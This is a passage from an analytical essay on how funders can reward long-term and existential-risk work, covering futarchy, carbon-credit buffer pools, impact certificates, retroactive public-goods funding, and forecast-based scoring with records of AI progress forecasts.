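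Manheim thinks a mediocre measurement scheme introduced too early is often far worse than none. He often prefers to measure without attaching rewards, for instance to find strong performers who can mentor weaker ones. This can be hard to sustain. For example, researchers developed a phonics test to identify children at risk of reading difficulties, but after British schools adopted it, it soon became a way to grade teachers and schools.

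### Futarchy and its outcome measure

In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson makes the most ambitious defence of an explicit measure. He proposes a form of government called futarchy, in which voters, usually through elected representatives, decide how to measure national welfare. Traders in betting markets then decide which policies would raise it.

Suppose officials will eventually score national welfare from 0 to 1. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays that score in dollars if a proposed policy becomes law, and a second contract that pays it if the policy does not. The exchange cancels all trades in a contract whose condition isn't met. If the first contract trades at 62 cents and the second at 58, traders expect the policy to raise welfare by 0.04. The policy becomes law if the first price stays clearly above the second for long enough.

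Hanson starts from the claim that governments often adopt policies experts already know to be harmful. In his short manifesto *Futarchy*, he argues that gross domestic product (GDP) "may be good enough" as a first measure of welfare, because high-GDP countries tend to be better places to live. Representatives could then add health, leisure, inequality and the environment to the measure. To make the figures harder to corrupt, several agencies would calculate them separately and the government would use the median.

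Hanson also proposes a safeguard against policies that exploit a flaw in the measure. Another market could veto a proposal if traders expected it to reduce welfare under the definition representatives would use a year later. Anyone who spotted the flaw could profit by betting that representatives would fix it.

He concedes that speculators would favour policies that raise the error in the measure as well as policies that raise real welfare. But he argues that firms face the same problem when they reward salespeople and chief executives, and usually manage it. He adds that anyone who learns from a crude measure and acts on it runs a similar risk.

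Hanson also answers Holmstrom and Milgrom. A teacher might reasonably object to being paid on a noisy measure of creativity because the teacher would bear the risk, but speculators are roughly neutral about risk and don't do the teaching. Hanson concludes that a national measure can include everything important, however noisy the data. This is a good reply for anything someone can measure at least roughly, but it doesn't address the case of the builder, who neglects unmeasured work even when indifferent to risk. If the national measure leaves something out, the markets will approve policies that sacrifice it, and ministries and firms will follow those policies.

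The writer Sunil Suri objected that futarchy would build Goodhart's law into government. In *Response to Suri Re Futarchy*, Hanson replies that democracies already use votes as their measure of success, and that politicians game this measure. He argues that every system has some measure that determines who wins. That is true, but it doesn't show that all measures are equally easy to exploit. Voters can punish a government for harm that nobody foresaw, whereas a formula doesn't count that harm until somebody revises it. The veto market reduces this disadvantage if the harm becomes known within a year or so.

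In *What Is Liberal Futarchy?*, Hanson also worries that a complicated measure could leave "more room for corruption and gaming", and he finds a simple one more attractive. His candidate is the total market price of everything people could sell if they left the country. The price of a house reflects schools, crime and much else, so the measure covers many things without listing them. Hanson's preference for simplicity conflicts with Manheim's case for diversification. An extra measure protects something people were neglecting but also gives them another number to manipulate, so there is no general way to settle the conflict.

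Hanson acknowledges that investors discount distant returns, so future generations soon count for almost nothing in prices. He would therefore also give heavy weight to a distant goal, such as getting a million people to live in space as soon as possible, but voters might not agree. *Seek What Outcomes Via Futarchy?* reports 25 polls that Hanson ran on the social network X, with unusually few responses. The median respondent chose a discount rate of 2.1% a year, at which a benefit 200 years away counts for about one sixty-fourth as much as the same benefit today. The space goal ranked 18th out of 32 outcomes. Seven of the 32, including some near the top, looked to Hanson like favoured policies for reaching other outcomes on the list. Democratic control of a measure therefore doesn't ensure that it tracks long-term value.

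### Planning for error in carbon markets

A carbon credit certifies that a project has prevented or removed one tonne of carbon dioxide emissions. A company can buy one to offset a tonne of its own. Because nobody can observe what would have happened without the project, the number of credits depends on an estimated baseline. Cabiyo and Field (2025), in *Embracing imperfection*, argue that such accounting may never be fully accurate, and that markets should expect overcrediting and build in a way to correct it. (Cabiyo's employer, Carbon Direct, stands to benefit if carbon markets work well.)

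Most buyers have no remedy when a project turns out to have received too many credits. The buyer has already emitted the carbon that the credits were supposed to offset, so the excess credits add to warming. Markets do insure against the later release of stored carbon. If a forest that earned credits burns down, the registry that issued them cancels replacement credits from a buffer pool, a shared reserve to which all projects contribute. At Verra, a large registry, the contribution is roughly 10% to 20% of a project's credits.

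Cabiyo and Field would extend this protection to accounting errors. The registry would at first release only as many credits as a cautious estimate supported, then recalculate when it adopted a better method. Suppose the central estimate for a project is 100,000 tonnes and the cautious estimate is 60,000. The registry releases 60,000 credits and holds 40,000. If a better method later gives 80,000 tonnes, the developer gets another 20,000 credits. If it gives 50,000, the registry cancels 10,000 of the credits it held to make up for the 10,000 it should not have released.

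Existing rules usually include a deduction for uncertainty, often 10% or less, which developers never get back. Under this proposal, a project that did well would recover its withheld credits, so honest developers would stand to gain from better measurement, but their income would be less predictable. Registries have a conflict of interest, because most earn a fee on each credit and would lose money by adopting a stricter method. Cabiyo and Field point to new independent bodies that write the standards without issuing the credits.

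A buffer pool works best when projects' errors are unrelated. If 100 projects of equal size have independent errors of about 20%, the error in their total is about 2%. If one optimistic assumption inflates every project's estimate by 20%, the total is also 20% too high. Cabiyo and Field accept that markets must remove such shared bias before a pool can be fully effective, and they think such bias has been common in credits for forest protection and renewable energy.

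*Systematic over‐crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program* estimates that the state issued 30.0 million tonnes of excess credits, more than the 24.6 million in its buffer pool, which also had to cover fires and droughts. A wider review, *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, estimates that less than 16% of the credits it studied represented real reductions, a shortfall too large for a 20% reserve to cover.

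### Which rules work without a check on the true goal?

An auditor can check whether an inspection took place without knowing whether inspections prevent catastrophes. Secret criteria, random checks and separating those who measure results from those who profit from them don't require that knowledge either. A funder of existential-risk reduction could use all of these safeguards now. They can protect a valid proxy from gaming, but they don't help if the proxy never tracked the risk.

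Weak incentives can also be set without measuring the true goal, but the designer must judge how much the unmeasured work matters. Suppose the foundation in the earlier example thinks an hour of trust-building is equally likely to be worth $60 or $120. Its best bonus is $15 an hour, which gains $45 a week if the value is $60 and loses $15 if it is $120. A $60 bonus gains nothing in the first case and loses $240 in the second. When a funder has little idea what a proxy leaves out, modest rewards are a reasonable choice. Diversification also requires judgement, because the designer needs some reason to think each new measure is related to the goal.

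Other rules need later evidence about the true goal. To drop misleading measures from a list, a third party needs some idea of which ones misled. Cabiyo and Field's registry needs a better estimate of what each project achieved. In carbon markets, researchers can often produce one by comparing a protected forest with similar unprotected forests. *Helping tropical forest protection keep up with a fast-changing world* (Swinfield, 2026) argues for certifying forest credits only after the fact, against a baseline that analysts keep updating. Brookings' *Improving Carbon Credit Markets* (2026) also recommends systematically evaluating projects after the fact.

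No such comparison is possible for an existential catastrophe. Manheim makes a related point about the Windfall Clause, a proposal under which AI companies would agree in advance to share extraordinary profits. The clause needs a measurable trigger, but nobody can validate it before the one-time event it is meant for. The problem is worse for futarchy, since a market can't pay out on bets if the world has ended. Hanson proposes that the welfare measure include a later estimate of the risk of destruction that humanity had run and escaped.

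Adjusting a funder's payments to match later risk estimates could work fairly well for asteroids, because a new sky survey can show that an earlier estimate was too high or too low. For engineered pathogens, the later estimate would be mostly expert opinion, so grantees would have a reason to influence the experts, and no later observation would reliably show that they had succeeded.

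## The view that long-term results should be paid for by later judgement

If payment for long-term work will end up depending on expert opinion, a funder could do without a formula from the start. It would say in general terms what it cares about, wait until people have done the work, and pay for whatever turned out to be valuable. There would be no fixed list of proxies for people to maximise. This approach is known as retroactive funding, and its supporters have proposed it for charities, software and governments.

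### Impact markets

People need money before they have results to show. An impact market gets it from investors, who pay for a project at the start and receive certificates, contracts that give the holder a share of the credit for what the project achieves. If the project goes well, a retroactive funder, typically a foundation, buys the certificates. Manifund, a charity that runs a website for funding projects, gives the example of an investor whose $3,000 stake amounts to half of a project's certificates. A foundation later values the project at $18,000, and the investor sells the stake for $9,000. (On Manifund, investors can only give such profits to charity.)

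The funder gains because it no longer has to predict which projects will succeed. Suppose five projects cost $10,000 each and only one will succeed. A foundation that backs all five spends $50,000 on one success. If it waits, it can pay $50,000 for the successful project alone and be no worse off, without studying the other four. Investors bear the losses on the failed projects, and they may know founders whom the foundation's staff would never meet.

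The most detailed plan comes from a small team called Impact Markets, which launched a marketplace in 2022. The team decided against telling investors in advance which metrics would count. They doubted that funders could usually describe the impact they wanted with metrics, and they thought that optimising for the few convenient measures most projects have would lead to terrible results. Investors would instead work out what funders valued by reading what they had written and talking to them.

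Some bias towards measurable work remains. Buyers need to know exactly what a certificate covers, or a seller could sell the credit for one fundraiser twice under two descriptions. A stronger community is harder to define than a research paper or a shipment of bed nets, so the team expected that it might attract less money.

Investors are also betting on what the foundation "will think" a project's impact was, rather than on the project's value, according to *Manifund prediction markets but charity*, a post on a personal blog.

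### A certificate cannot be worth less than nothing

*Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* (2022) makes the main objection to these markets. A project's certificates are worth nothing whether it does terrible harm or has no effect at all, so an investor who cares only about profit has no reason to prefer no effect to harm. The Impact Markets team had also seen the problem, and one of its members, Denis Drescher, called it "distribution mismatch".

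Suppose a project costs $50,000 and a funder will pay the full value of any success.

| Outcome | Chance | Value to the world | Value of the certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 10% | +$1 million | $1 million |
| No effect | 70% | $0 | $0 |
| Harm | 20% | −$5 million | $0 |
| Average | | −$900,000 | $100,000 |

Investors can expect to double their money by funding a project that everyone believes will do $900,000 of harm on average. Short selling the certificates doesn't prevent this, because they are worth $100,000 on average and anyone who sells them short for less should expect to lose money.

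The same arithmetic applies at any scale. If investors see a 10% chance that a future funder will pay $1 billion for a company's certificates, those certificates are worth about $100 million today, even if everyone now thinks that founding the company would be a mistake. Extinction makes the incentive worse because money is useless once nobody is left, so an investor would lose nothing of value through even a large fine for causing it.

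### How far the replies go

The Impact Markets team proposed that funders never pay more than a project's expected value when it began. In the example that value is negative, so even a lucky success would earn nothing and investors would not fund the project.

Taken literally, this rule also discourages good long shots. Without the chance of harm, the project would have an expected value of $100,000. If a funder will pay no more than that, and the project has a one in ten chance of success, the certificates are worth $10,000 at the start and nobody will cover the $50,000 cost. A funder could instead pay the full value of a success if the project had been a good bet, and nothing if it had been a bad one.

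Judges would then have to work out what the odds had been. Before costs, the project was a good bet only if the chance of harm was below 2%. People who have just watched something succeed tend to underestimate how risky it was. If judges put the chance of harm at 1% when it had been 20%, they would pay the full $1 million. One proposal is to run a prediction market on each project from the start, so that judges can look up what people expected at the time.

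Careful funders can't correct the price by themselves either, because it depends on the highest amount any future funder will pay. If nine foundations refuse to buy and a tenth would pay $1 million for a success, the certificates in the example are still worth $100,000. Ordinary grants have a similar weakness, since one careless foundation can support a project that all the others reject. But that foundation has to believe in the project beforehand, whereas an impact market can fund a project nobody believes in, as long as somebody might admire the result.

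The team also relied on vetting. It ran the marketplace on its own server, could delete any certificate, and was willing to make the site invitation-only. These controls would probably keep the worst projects off that site, but not off a rival site with looser rules. Vetting also requires staff to judge each project's risks in advance, which is much of the work that retroactive funding was meant to save.

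Readers commenting on the objection suggested making projects pay for harm. Each project would put down a deposit, which the funder would destroy if the project turned out to be harmful. In the example, investors would lose the deposit one time in five, so a deposit of $250,000 would cancel the expected profit of $50,000. If the harm were a hundred times rarer and a hundred times larger, the project would be just as bad on average, but the deposit would have to be $25 million.

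Compulsory insurance handles rare harms better. An insurer that expected to pay out $1 million on average would charge at least that much, and no investor would pay that premium for certificates worth $100,000. This works if somebody can assess the harm afterwards and the insurer can afford to pay for it, but no insurer can cover extinction.

Defenders also point out that ordinary companies have the same one-sided payoffs, since shareholders can't lose more than they invest. Most societies accept this because it encourages new ventures. Prize contests also reward only success, and they don't seem to cause catastrophes routinely. The critics answer that a company usually grows if it is useful and stops if it isn't, and that people it injures can sue. They worry about actions that do lasting damage the first time anyone tries them. They add that most of the attention in such fields now comes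 from people sincerely trying to help, and that a market could draw in people looking for long shots.

The comparison with companies seems fair for bed nets and conferences, where mistakes are limited and someone will notice them. It is much weaker for dangerous virology experiments, which are closer to the work an existential-risk funder would have to judge.

### Paying politicians for how things turn out

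Politicians face a similar problem, because voters judge them long before the effects of their laws are clear. Wolfe (2008), in *The Shadows of Future Generations*, proposes tying American legislators' pensions to the long-run results of their votes. Legislators would buy a $100 "yea" contract when they vote for a bill and a $100 "nay" contract when they vote against it. If a law to cut carbon emissions worked as promised, the yea contracts would rise in value and their owners would retire on larger pensions. Current and former legislators could trade the contracts, so the price would reflect how well they expected the law to work, even before all its effects had occurred.

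The scheme would be voluntary, though Wolfe thinks a legislator who stayed out would look suspiciously uninterested in the future. He acknowledges that it might create more career politicians, who would fight to protect their earlier bets. Some of the calculations would also be distasteful, such as how much to cut a politician's pension for a soldier's death.

Wolfe's plan only partly fits this view, because each law would state in advance what it should achieve and how to measure it. The pensions of the people who wrote those measures would depend on them. Since both contracts cost $100 whatever the odds, a majority that set itself an easy target would be buying yea contracts for less than they were worth.

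In *Securing Political Accountability to Future Generations with Retrospective Accountability*, the philosopher Tyler John proposes an assembly of randomly chosen citizens who would serve for three to five years and advise the government on behalf of future generations. Thirty years later, another assembly would decide how large a bonus to add to the original members' pensions.

On its own, that would encourage members to look about thirty years ahead. John extends the horizon by having each assembly judge the previous one both on its policies and on how well it judged its own predecessors. The 2030 assembly would want to please the 2060 assembly, which would want the 2090 assembly to approve of its verdict. Each assembly would inherit a scorecard and could rewrite it, and its successors would judge whether it had chosen good measures. The scorecard might include economic growth, the number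 of nuclear weapons, or prediction-market estimates of existential risk.

If everyone knows which assembly will be the last, that assembly has no bonus to protect. Each earlier one must then be confident that its successors expect the last assembly to judge fairly anyway, perhaps out of a sense of justice, as juries do. If that confidence fails, so does the whole chain. John therefore also considers a version with no known end, for which the economist Charlotte Siegmann supplies a proof. The chain can hold if

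γ < 1 − δ

Here γ is the pleasure that members get from giving their predecessors a dollar, measured in dollars of their own, and 1 − δ is what a dollar of future bonus is worth to them now. Suppose members have an 80% chance of living to collect the bonus, the scheme has a 70% chance of surviving, and members value money thirty years away at half as much as money now. A dollar of bonus is then worth 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 28 cents. The condition holds if giving a predecessor a dollar is worth less than 28 cents to them. If they were more generous than that, each generation would need a larger bonus than the last to keep it from giving undeserved rewards.

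The proof shows that an assembly will do what it expects its successors to reward, but not that those successors will reward concern for the future. A line of assemblies that paid every predecessor in full, whatever it had done, would be just as stable. John thinks this is unlikely, because people tend to follow the stated purpose of an office and a government would abolish a corrupt assembly and cancel its members' bonuses. But elsewhere he suggests that a separate panel should still judge and pay the members if the government abolishes the assembly. This arrangement would reassure honest members but also make abolition less of a threat to corrupt ones.

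John admits that nobody has tried anything like this. He thinks it might get politicians to look a hundred to a thousand years ahead, but probably not a million.

### When the evaluators' taste becomes the target

Later judgement removes the formula, but people still have a target because they now have a reason to do whatever the evaluators will like. Unlike a fixed index, a judge who noticed that scientists had stopped reporting accidents could refuse to reward the inspections that had scared them off. But a judge can also reward fame or a good story, which wouldn't affect a count of inspections.

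The largest experiment suggests that this is a serious problem. Optimism, a blockchain network built on another, Ethereum, set aside a fifth of its digital tokens to reward useful work after the fact. *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding* reports that the 24 judges in the first round couldn't tell large impacts from small ones, and that the third round gave judges more than they could take in. *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding* says that very large rounds "devolve into popularity contests". Optimism's *RetroPGF 3 learnings reflections* reports that most of the top 30 recipients in the third round served Ethereum as a whole. The fifth of projects that brought Optimism the most fee revenue received only 5% of the rewards. Revenue is only a proxy for usefulness, but the result does show that the judges' taste differed from the sponsor's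 aims.

Optimism responded by moving back towards formulas. The fourth round relied on metrics, and by the seventh season, as cerv1.eth explains in *Retro Funding S7*, members voted on algorithms to score the projects rather than on the projects themselves. A programme that begins by rejecting fixed measures can end up with one because judges with too much to read need a summary. Once participants know which summary the judges use, they can optimise for it.

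Optimism also struggled to tell whether the programme worked. Its *S7 ROI Summary & Learnings* reports that staff found it hard to reduce the programme's impact to a single metric or to work out who deserved credit for what. *Collective Year 4 Budget Update and Year 5 Budget Outlook* (2026) reports that the network has paused retroactive funding after committing 81.4 million tokens, 9.5% of the amount set aside, and plans to release none between May 2026 and April 2027. Optimism says it wants to evaluate what it has already paid for and make sure that future rewards fit its strategy. It was also cutting other spending at the time, so the pause isn't clear evidence of whether the method works.

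Trials with investors have been much smaller. In 2023 the blog Astral Codex Ten ran one for forecasting-related projects, and five judges valued the results about six months later. The blog's *Impact market mini grants results* reports that investors spent $33,220 on 18 projects, which the judges valued at $21,125. After the organisers raised their offers for two favourites, the total rose to $31,125 and three projects had made a profit. The best-funded project received $8,000, though the judges struggled to see what it added. They valued a forecasting news site at $6,000, but no investor had backed it, partly because its founder had priced it at $20,000.

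The judges also disagreed with each other. One valued an unfinished project in India at $50,000, while the median valuation was $1,000. The organiser, who gave the trial 4 out of 10, had hoped that certificates would free funders from "having to play prophet", but the judges still had to guess how this project would turn out.

Manifund (2024) then reported on three more rounds. In one of them, 12 projects raised about $50,000, and five funders agreed to judge the results in 2025. Manifund told participants only to aim for the funders' broad goals, which made it harder for investors to predict what would earn a reward. This difficulty seems hard to avoid, because a vague standard is harder to game but gives people less reason to invest. In another round, the best projects had attracted no early investment, so an ordinary prize would have worked as well. Manifund had still not found a case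 in which certificates led to better funding decisions.

Two years later, in *What happened to impact markets* (2026), one of Manifund's founders concludes that the small tests "didn't pan out" because the benefits didn't justify the complexity. He argues that ordinary companies set up by charitable founders could provide many of the same benefits. Small funders could buy shares in these companies, and large funders could pay them prizes for good work. He still thinks impact markets are the best known way to coordinate philanthropy on a large scale. The trials were too small and short to settle whether he is right, as they lasted only months. They also didn't test the objection about one-sided payoffs, which would require projects capable of serious harm.

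### When no evaluator survives

Evaluators can look back only from a world that survived, and a safe century gives them almost no evidence of whether a project cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 9% or raised it to 11%. If payment depended on whether the world survived, the two kinds of project would earn almost the same.

John's assemblies would have this problem too. A policy that raised the chance of extinction from 10% to 11% would make members only about 1% less likely to collect their bonuses. If it also made the survivors richer, and they paid 5% larger bonuses in gratitude, the members' expected bonuses would rise. Extinction could also kill the members themselves, but that is equally true of politicians today.

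Evaluators could avoid rewarding luck by judging the risk that people took, whatever happened afterwards. John leaves open whether assemblies should judge results or the quality of decisions given what was known at the time. For existential risk, judging decisions seems the only workable choice. Later judges might have advantages such as better science or records of near misses that officials once kept secret, but they would still be estimating the probability of something that didn't happen.

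Manifund's founder half-jokes that the final buyer of impact will be God, or a future superintelligence that shares human values. Either might know how close the world had come to disaster. Human evaluators would have to estimate the odds, which people can do without waiting until the end of the century.

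## The view that forecasts should stand in for long-term results

A funder that can't observe a result can still ask good forecasters how likely it is. If they put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 10% without a programme and 9% with it, the programme counts as reducing the risk by one percentage point, and the funder can pay for that reduction straight away. Futarchy would take these forecasts from betting markets, while other proposals would use panels of forecasters.

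Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, would have panels score policies by their absolute risk mitigation:

P(catastrophe without the policy) − P(catastrophe with the policy)

Dividing the reduction in risk by cost allows comparisons between policies. If one policy cuts the risk by 1 point for $1 million and another cuts it by 2 points for $100 million, the first is fifty times better per dollar. A government with $100 million to spend on a single policy should still pick the second.

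An ordinary conditional forecast can get even the direction of a policy's effect wrong. Governments may spend most on biosecurity when a dangerous pandemic looks likely, so catastrophe could be more common in the futures with high spending even if the spending helps. Karger and colleagues therefore ask forecasters to imagine that the policy takes effect immediately and everything else stays the same. Nobody can check the answer, because that world will not exist. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes one way to test the skill. Researchers are asking AI forecasters about the computer strategy game Freeciv, where the researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

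### Questions that resolve soon

Forecasting's reputation comes from questions that were answered within months or a few years. IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, began a series of forecasting tournaments in 2010. A team led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock won the first two rounds, and most of its members were not subject experts. Its best performers became known as superforecasters. Because the answers came so soon, the organisers could pay people for accuracy, find out who was good and give feedback.

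Benjamin Tereick, in *Creating short term proxies for long term forecasts*, wants to recover those advantages for distant events. He uses short-term proxy questions, which resolve soon and are informative about something much later. In his example, whether an AI will win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2027 is a proxy for whether an AI will have superhuman abilities across a broad range of cognitive tasks by 2072.

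Two probabilities describe how good such a question is. Its sensitivity is the chance of a yes if the distant event is going to happen, and its specificity is the chance of a no if it isn't. A perfect question scores 1 on both. A question can score 1 on only one of them and still be almost uninformative. For example, if the question is whether broadly superhuman AI will exist by 2027, a yes would settle whether it will exist by 2072, but a no would be little evidence either way.

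Real numbers exist for a question similar to Tereick's. In 2022 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a bet about the Olympiad with the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), Christiano put the chance of an AI gold by 2025 below 8%. He said a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI (AI that changes society drastically) by 2040 from 25% to 40%. If we treat the chance of a gold as exactly 8%, his beliefs imply the following for 1,000 possible futures.

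| | Transformative AI by 2040 | None by 2040 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold by 2025 | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| No gold by 2025 | 218 | 702 | 920 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

The sensitivity is 32/250, or 13%, and the specificity is 702/750, or 94%. A yes would raise Christiano's probability from 25% to 40%, but a no would lower it only to about 24%. Tereick suggests valuing a question by how much its answer should improve a forecast's logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happens. By this measure, the Olympiad question would remove less than 1% of Christiano's uncertainty on average, because he thought a yes so unlikely. If he had thought a yes 40% likely, and it would still have raised his probability to 40%, the question would have removed about 7%.

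Tereick would have domain experts write the questions, because they can think of possibilities that others would miss, such as a government department for AI alignment. Forecasters would then estimate three probabilities: that the answer will be yes, that the distant event will happen if the answer is yes, and that it will happen if the answer is no. Everything in the table follows from these three numbers, so the funder can calculate the question's value and pay its writer immediately.

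Paying the forecasters is harder because, while their forecast of the near event earns an ordinary accuracy score when it resolves, their conditional forecast of the distant event does not resolve for decades. Tereick adapts a "truth serum", a scheme that compares each answer with other people's. Suppose Ana gives an AI a 40% chance of winning the medal, and gives superhuman AI a 70% chance if that happens. The organiser draws two other forecasters at random. Ben said 45% and 65%, and Carla said 10% and 30%. Ben is closer to Ana on both forecasts, so she keeps her full score. If Ben had said 20% for superhuman AI, Carla would have been closer on that forecast and Ana would have received a penalty.

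The idea is that people who know similar things should agree about both the near event and the distant one. This works if both events and forecasters' private knowledge depend on the same underlying facts, such as physical limits on computing. But two people who share a mistaken theory would also agree about both events, and so pass the test.

### What the gold medal changed

In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that an AI model had scored 35 out of 42 at the Olympiad, the threshold for gold. Tereick's question had resolved yes two years before its deadline. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026) reports that, a year later, two Chinese companies' models got full marks.

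Longer-range forecasts did not jump in response. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks well-known forecasters who have published more than one forecast. During 2025, several of them moved their dates later, as did the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus, and only one, the writer Benjamin Todd, moved his earlier. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved their dates earlier, which FutureSearch links to rapid progress at Anthropic. The medal may have led some people to favour earlier dates in 2025, but if so, other news outweighed it.

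One likely reason is that much of the information had come out before the contest, so many people who cared about the question had already adjusted their expectations. The median predicted date for an AI gold was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later and 2026 by July 2024.

The medal also turned out to be a weak test. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) cites the difficulty ratings that the American team's coach gives Olympiad problems. The models solved the five problems rated 25 or below and failed the sixth, which was rated 50. In May, a Google system had already solved a problem rated 30 from a similar contest. The models could therefore win gold without showing any new ability except greater reliability, and only very rapid progress would have let them solve the sixth problem. Forecasters might have learned more from a question about whether a model would solve a problem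 rated 40, but only in a year when the Olympiad included one.

This complicates paying question writers immediately, because the payment depends on what forecasters expect to learn, and they may expect more than they get. Tereick's alternative is to wait until the near event resolves and pay for the actual fall in disagreement about the distant one. Under that rule, the Olympiad question would probably have earned little. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that some people expect AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human cognitive work) late because they think test scores mean less, not because they expect lower scores. Higher scores therefore won't bring them closer to people who expect AGI sooner.

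### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Karger and colleagues go further and score forecasts without waiting for any event. In reciprocal scoring, the organiser randomly assigns highly accurate forecasters to separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. A team can find out within days how well it predicted the other team's 25-year forecast of an engineered pandemic. The method can also score judgements that no event will ever settle, such as which policy would cut risk most.

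This is an intersubjective measure, which means it scores people against other people's judgements. The idea comes from John Maynard Keynes's imaginary beauty contest, in which players win by picking the faces that other players will pick. The hope is that forecasters who can't talk to the other team, but know its members are careful, will do best by working out the true answer and assuming the other team will too. In an earlier experiment, Karger and colleagues found that forecasters who predicted each other's forecasts were often as accurate as those who predicted events. That experiment covered questions whose answers could be checked, and nobody knows how far the result extends to other questions.

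Collusion and lazy guessing can break the scheme, so the rules have to discourage both. Shared error is harder to deal with. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that teams may converge on a misconception, and that this risk is greatest when the teams are judging the effects of policies.

In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave the eventual Olympiad result a probability of only 2.3%. Reciprocal scoring would have rewarded a superforecaster who privately put it at 30%, but knew that colleagues would say about 2%, for reporting 2%. The Brier score, a common accuracy measure that runs here from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible, would later have been 1.92 for that report and 0.98 for the honest one. The Olympiad result showed within three years that the consensus was wrong, but an equally mistaken consensus about extinction could last indefinitely.

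Karger and colleagues' method of choosing questions has a milder form of the same weakness. They score a question by its evidence ratio, which is the gap between the average forecasts after a yes and after a no, divided by the typical spread among forecasters within each case. In their illustration, the chance of explosive economic growth by 2045 is 45% if AI performs strongly on a software test by 2030 and 10% if it doesn't. If forecasters in each case typically differ by 10 points, the ratio is 3.5. A question about a baseball team's victory scores zero because the chance is 15% either way. But if the spread on the AI question shrank to 5 points because everyone had read the same persuasive essay, its ratio would double to 7, whether or not the essay was right.

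### A difference of one in a million

Most grants have a tiny effect compared with the risk they address. Suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI is about 0.1, and a good grant lowers it by 0.000001, to 0.099999. If forecasters' errors are independent and typically about five percentage points, the average of 10,000 forecasters is still off by about 0.05 percentage points, which is 500 times the effect of the grant. Reducing the error to the size of the effect would take 2.5 billion forecasters.

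A betting market does no better, because a trader who noticed that the price was wrong by one in a million could expect a return of about 0.001% over the next century.

Real forecasters' errors also aren't independent. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, according to Longterm Wiki. This gap is about 26,000 times the effect of the grant, and adding more members to either group would not close it.

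Asking each forecaster directly for the difference helps, because an error in their estimate of the overall risk then partly cancels out. But Karger and colleagues note that people exaggerate very small probabilities when a question draws attention to them and ignore them otherwise.

Splitting the effect into steps gives forecasters more manageable numbers. If the grant raises the chance of a treaty by 0.1 percentage points, and the treaty would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, the grant cuts the risk by one in a million. But the errors multiply too, so a panel that overstates each step tenfold overstates the grant's effect a hundredfold. Forecasts seem to me unsuited to effects this small.

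Forecasts are better suited to judging whole programmes than single grants. If 10,000 grants each cut the risk by 0.0001 percentage points and their effects add up, the programme cuts it by one percentage point. A panel of forecasters might detect a change of that size, though it could not tell which grants produced it.

### Forecasters' record on AI

The 2022 tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts, and 38 of its 172 questions have now resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave the outcomes on four measures of AI progress an average probability of 9.7%, while experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology.

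Later forecasts have also generally underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most and experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
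|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 | $4.50 a kilogram (superforecasters) | $7.50 a kilogram |

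The mathematics forecasts were wrong even at short range. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters, human and AI, still put the chance of a solution that year at 5%, but an AI solved one of the problems that September.

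Some forecasts overestimated the pace of AI progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their unusually fast scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment or economic output so far.

Forecasts that expect AGI too late would misdirect money. Suppose a project cuts existential risk by one percentage point if AGI arrives by 2030 and does nothing otherwise. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, and experts gave a 9% chance. On those figures, the experts would value the project nine times as highly as the superforecasters would.

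The tournament gives funders little reason to settle such disputes by trusting whoever did best on short-run questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and individuals in both groups failed to beat simple rules such as assuming no change. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, so a panel is still better than a single adviser. More questions resolve in 2030 and may show whether accuracy over eight years is a better guide.

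AI forecasters make panels much cheaper. Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found no statistically significant difference between a team of professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems on ordinary short-run questions. But a funder comparing the world with and without a grant needs answers to conditional questions. According to Alexander, AI systems did significantly worse on these when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier.

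### When people are paid to move the forecast

Once a grant depends on a panel's forecast of risk, the forecast becomes a target. Grantees can lower it by making the world safer, but also by reassuring the panel or withholding bad news. For example, a team that discovers an easier way to make a dangerous pathogen does useful work if it discreetly warns the authorities. But the panel will raise its estimate of the risk if it learns of the discovery, so a funder that pays for lower forecasts would penalize the team for telling the panel.

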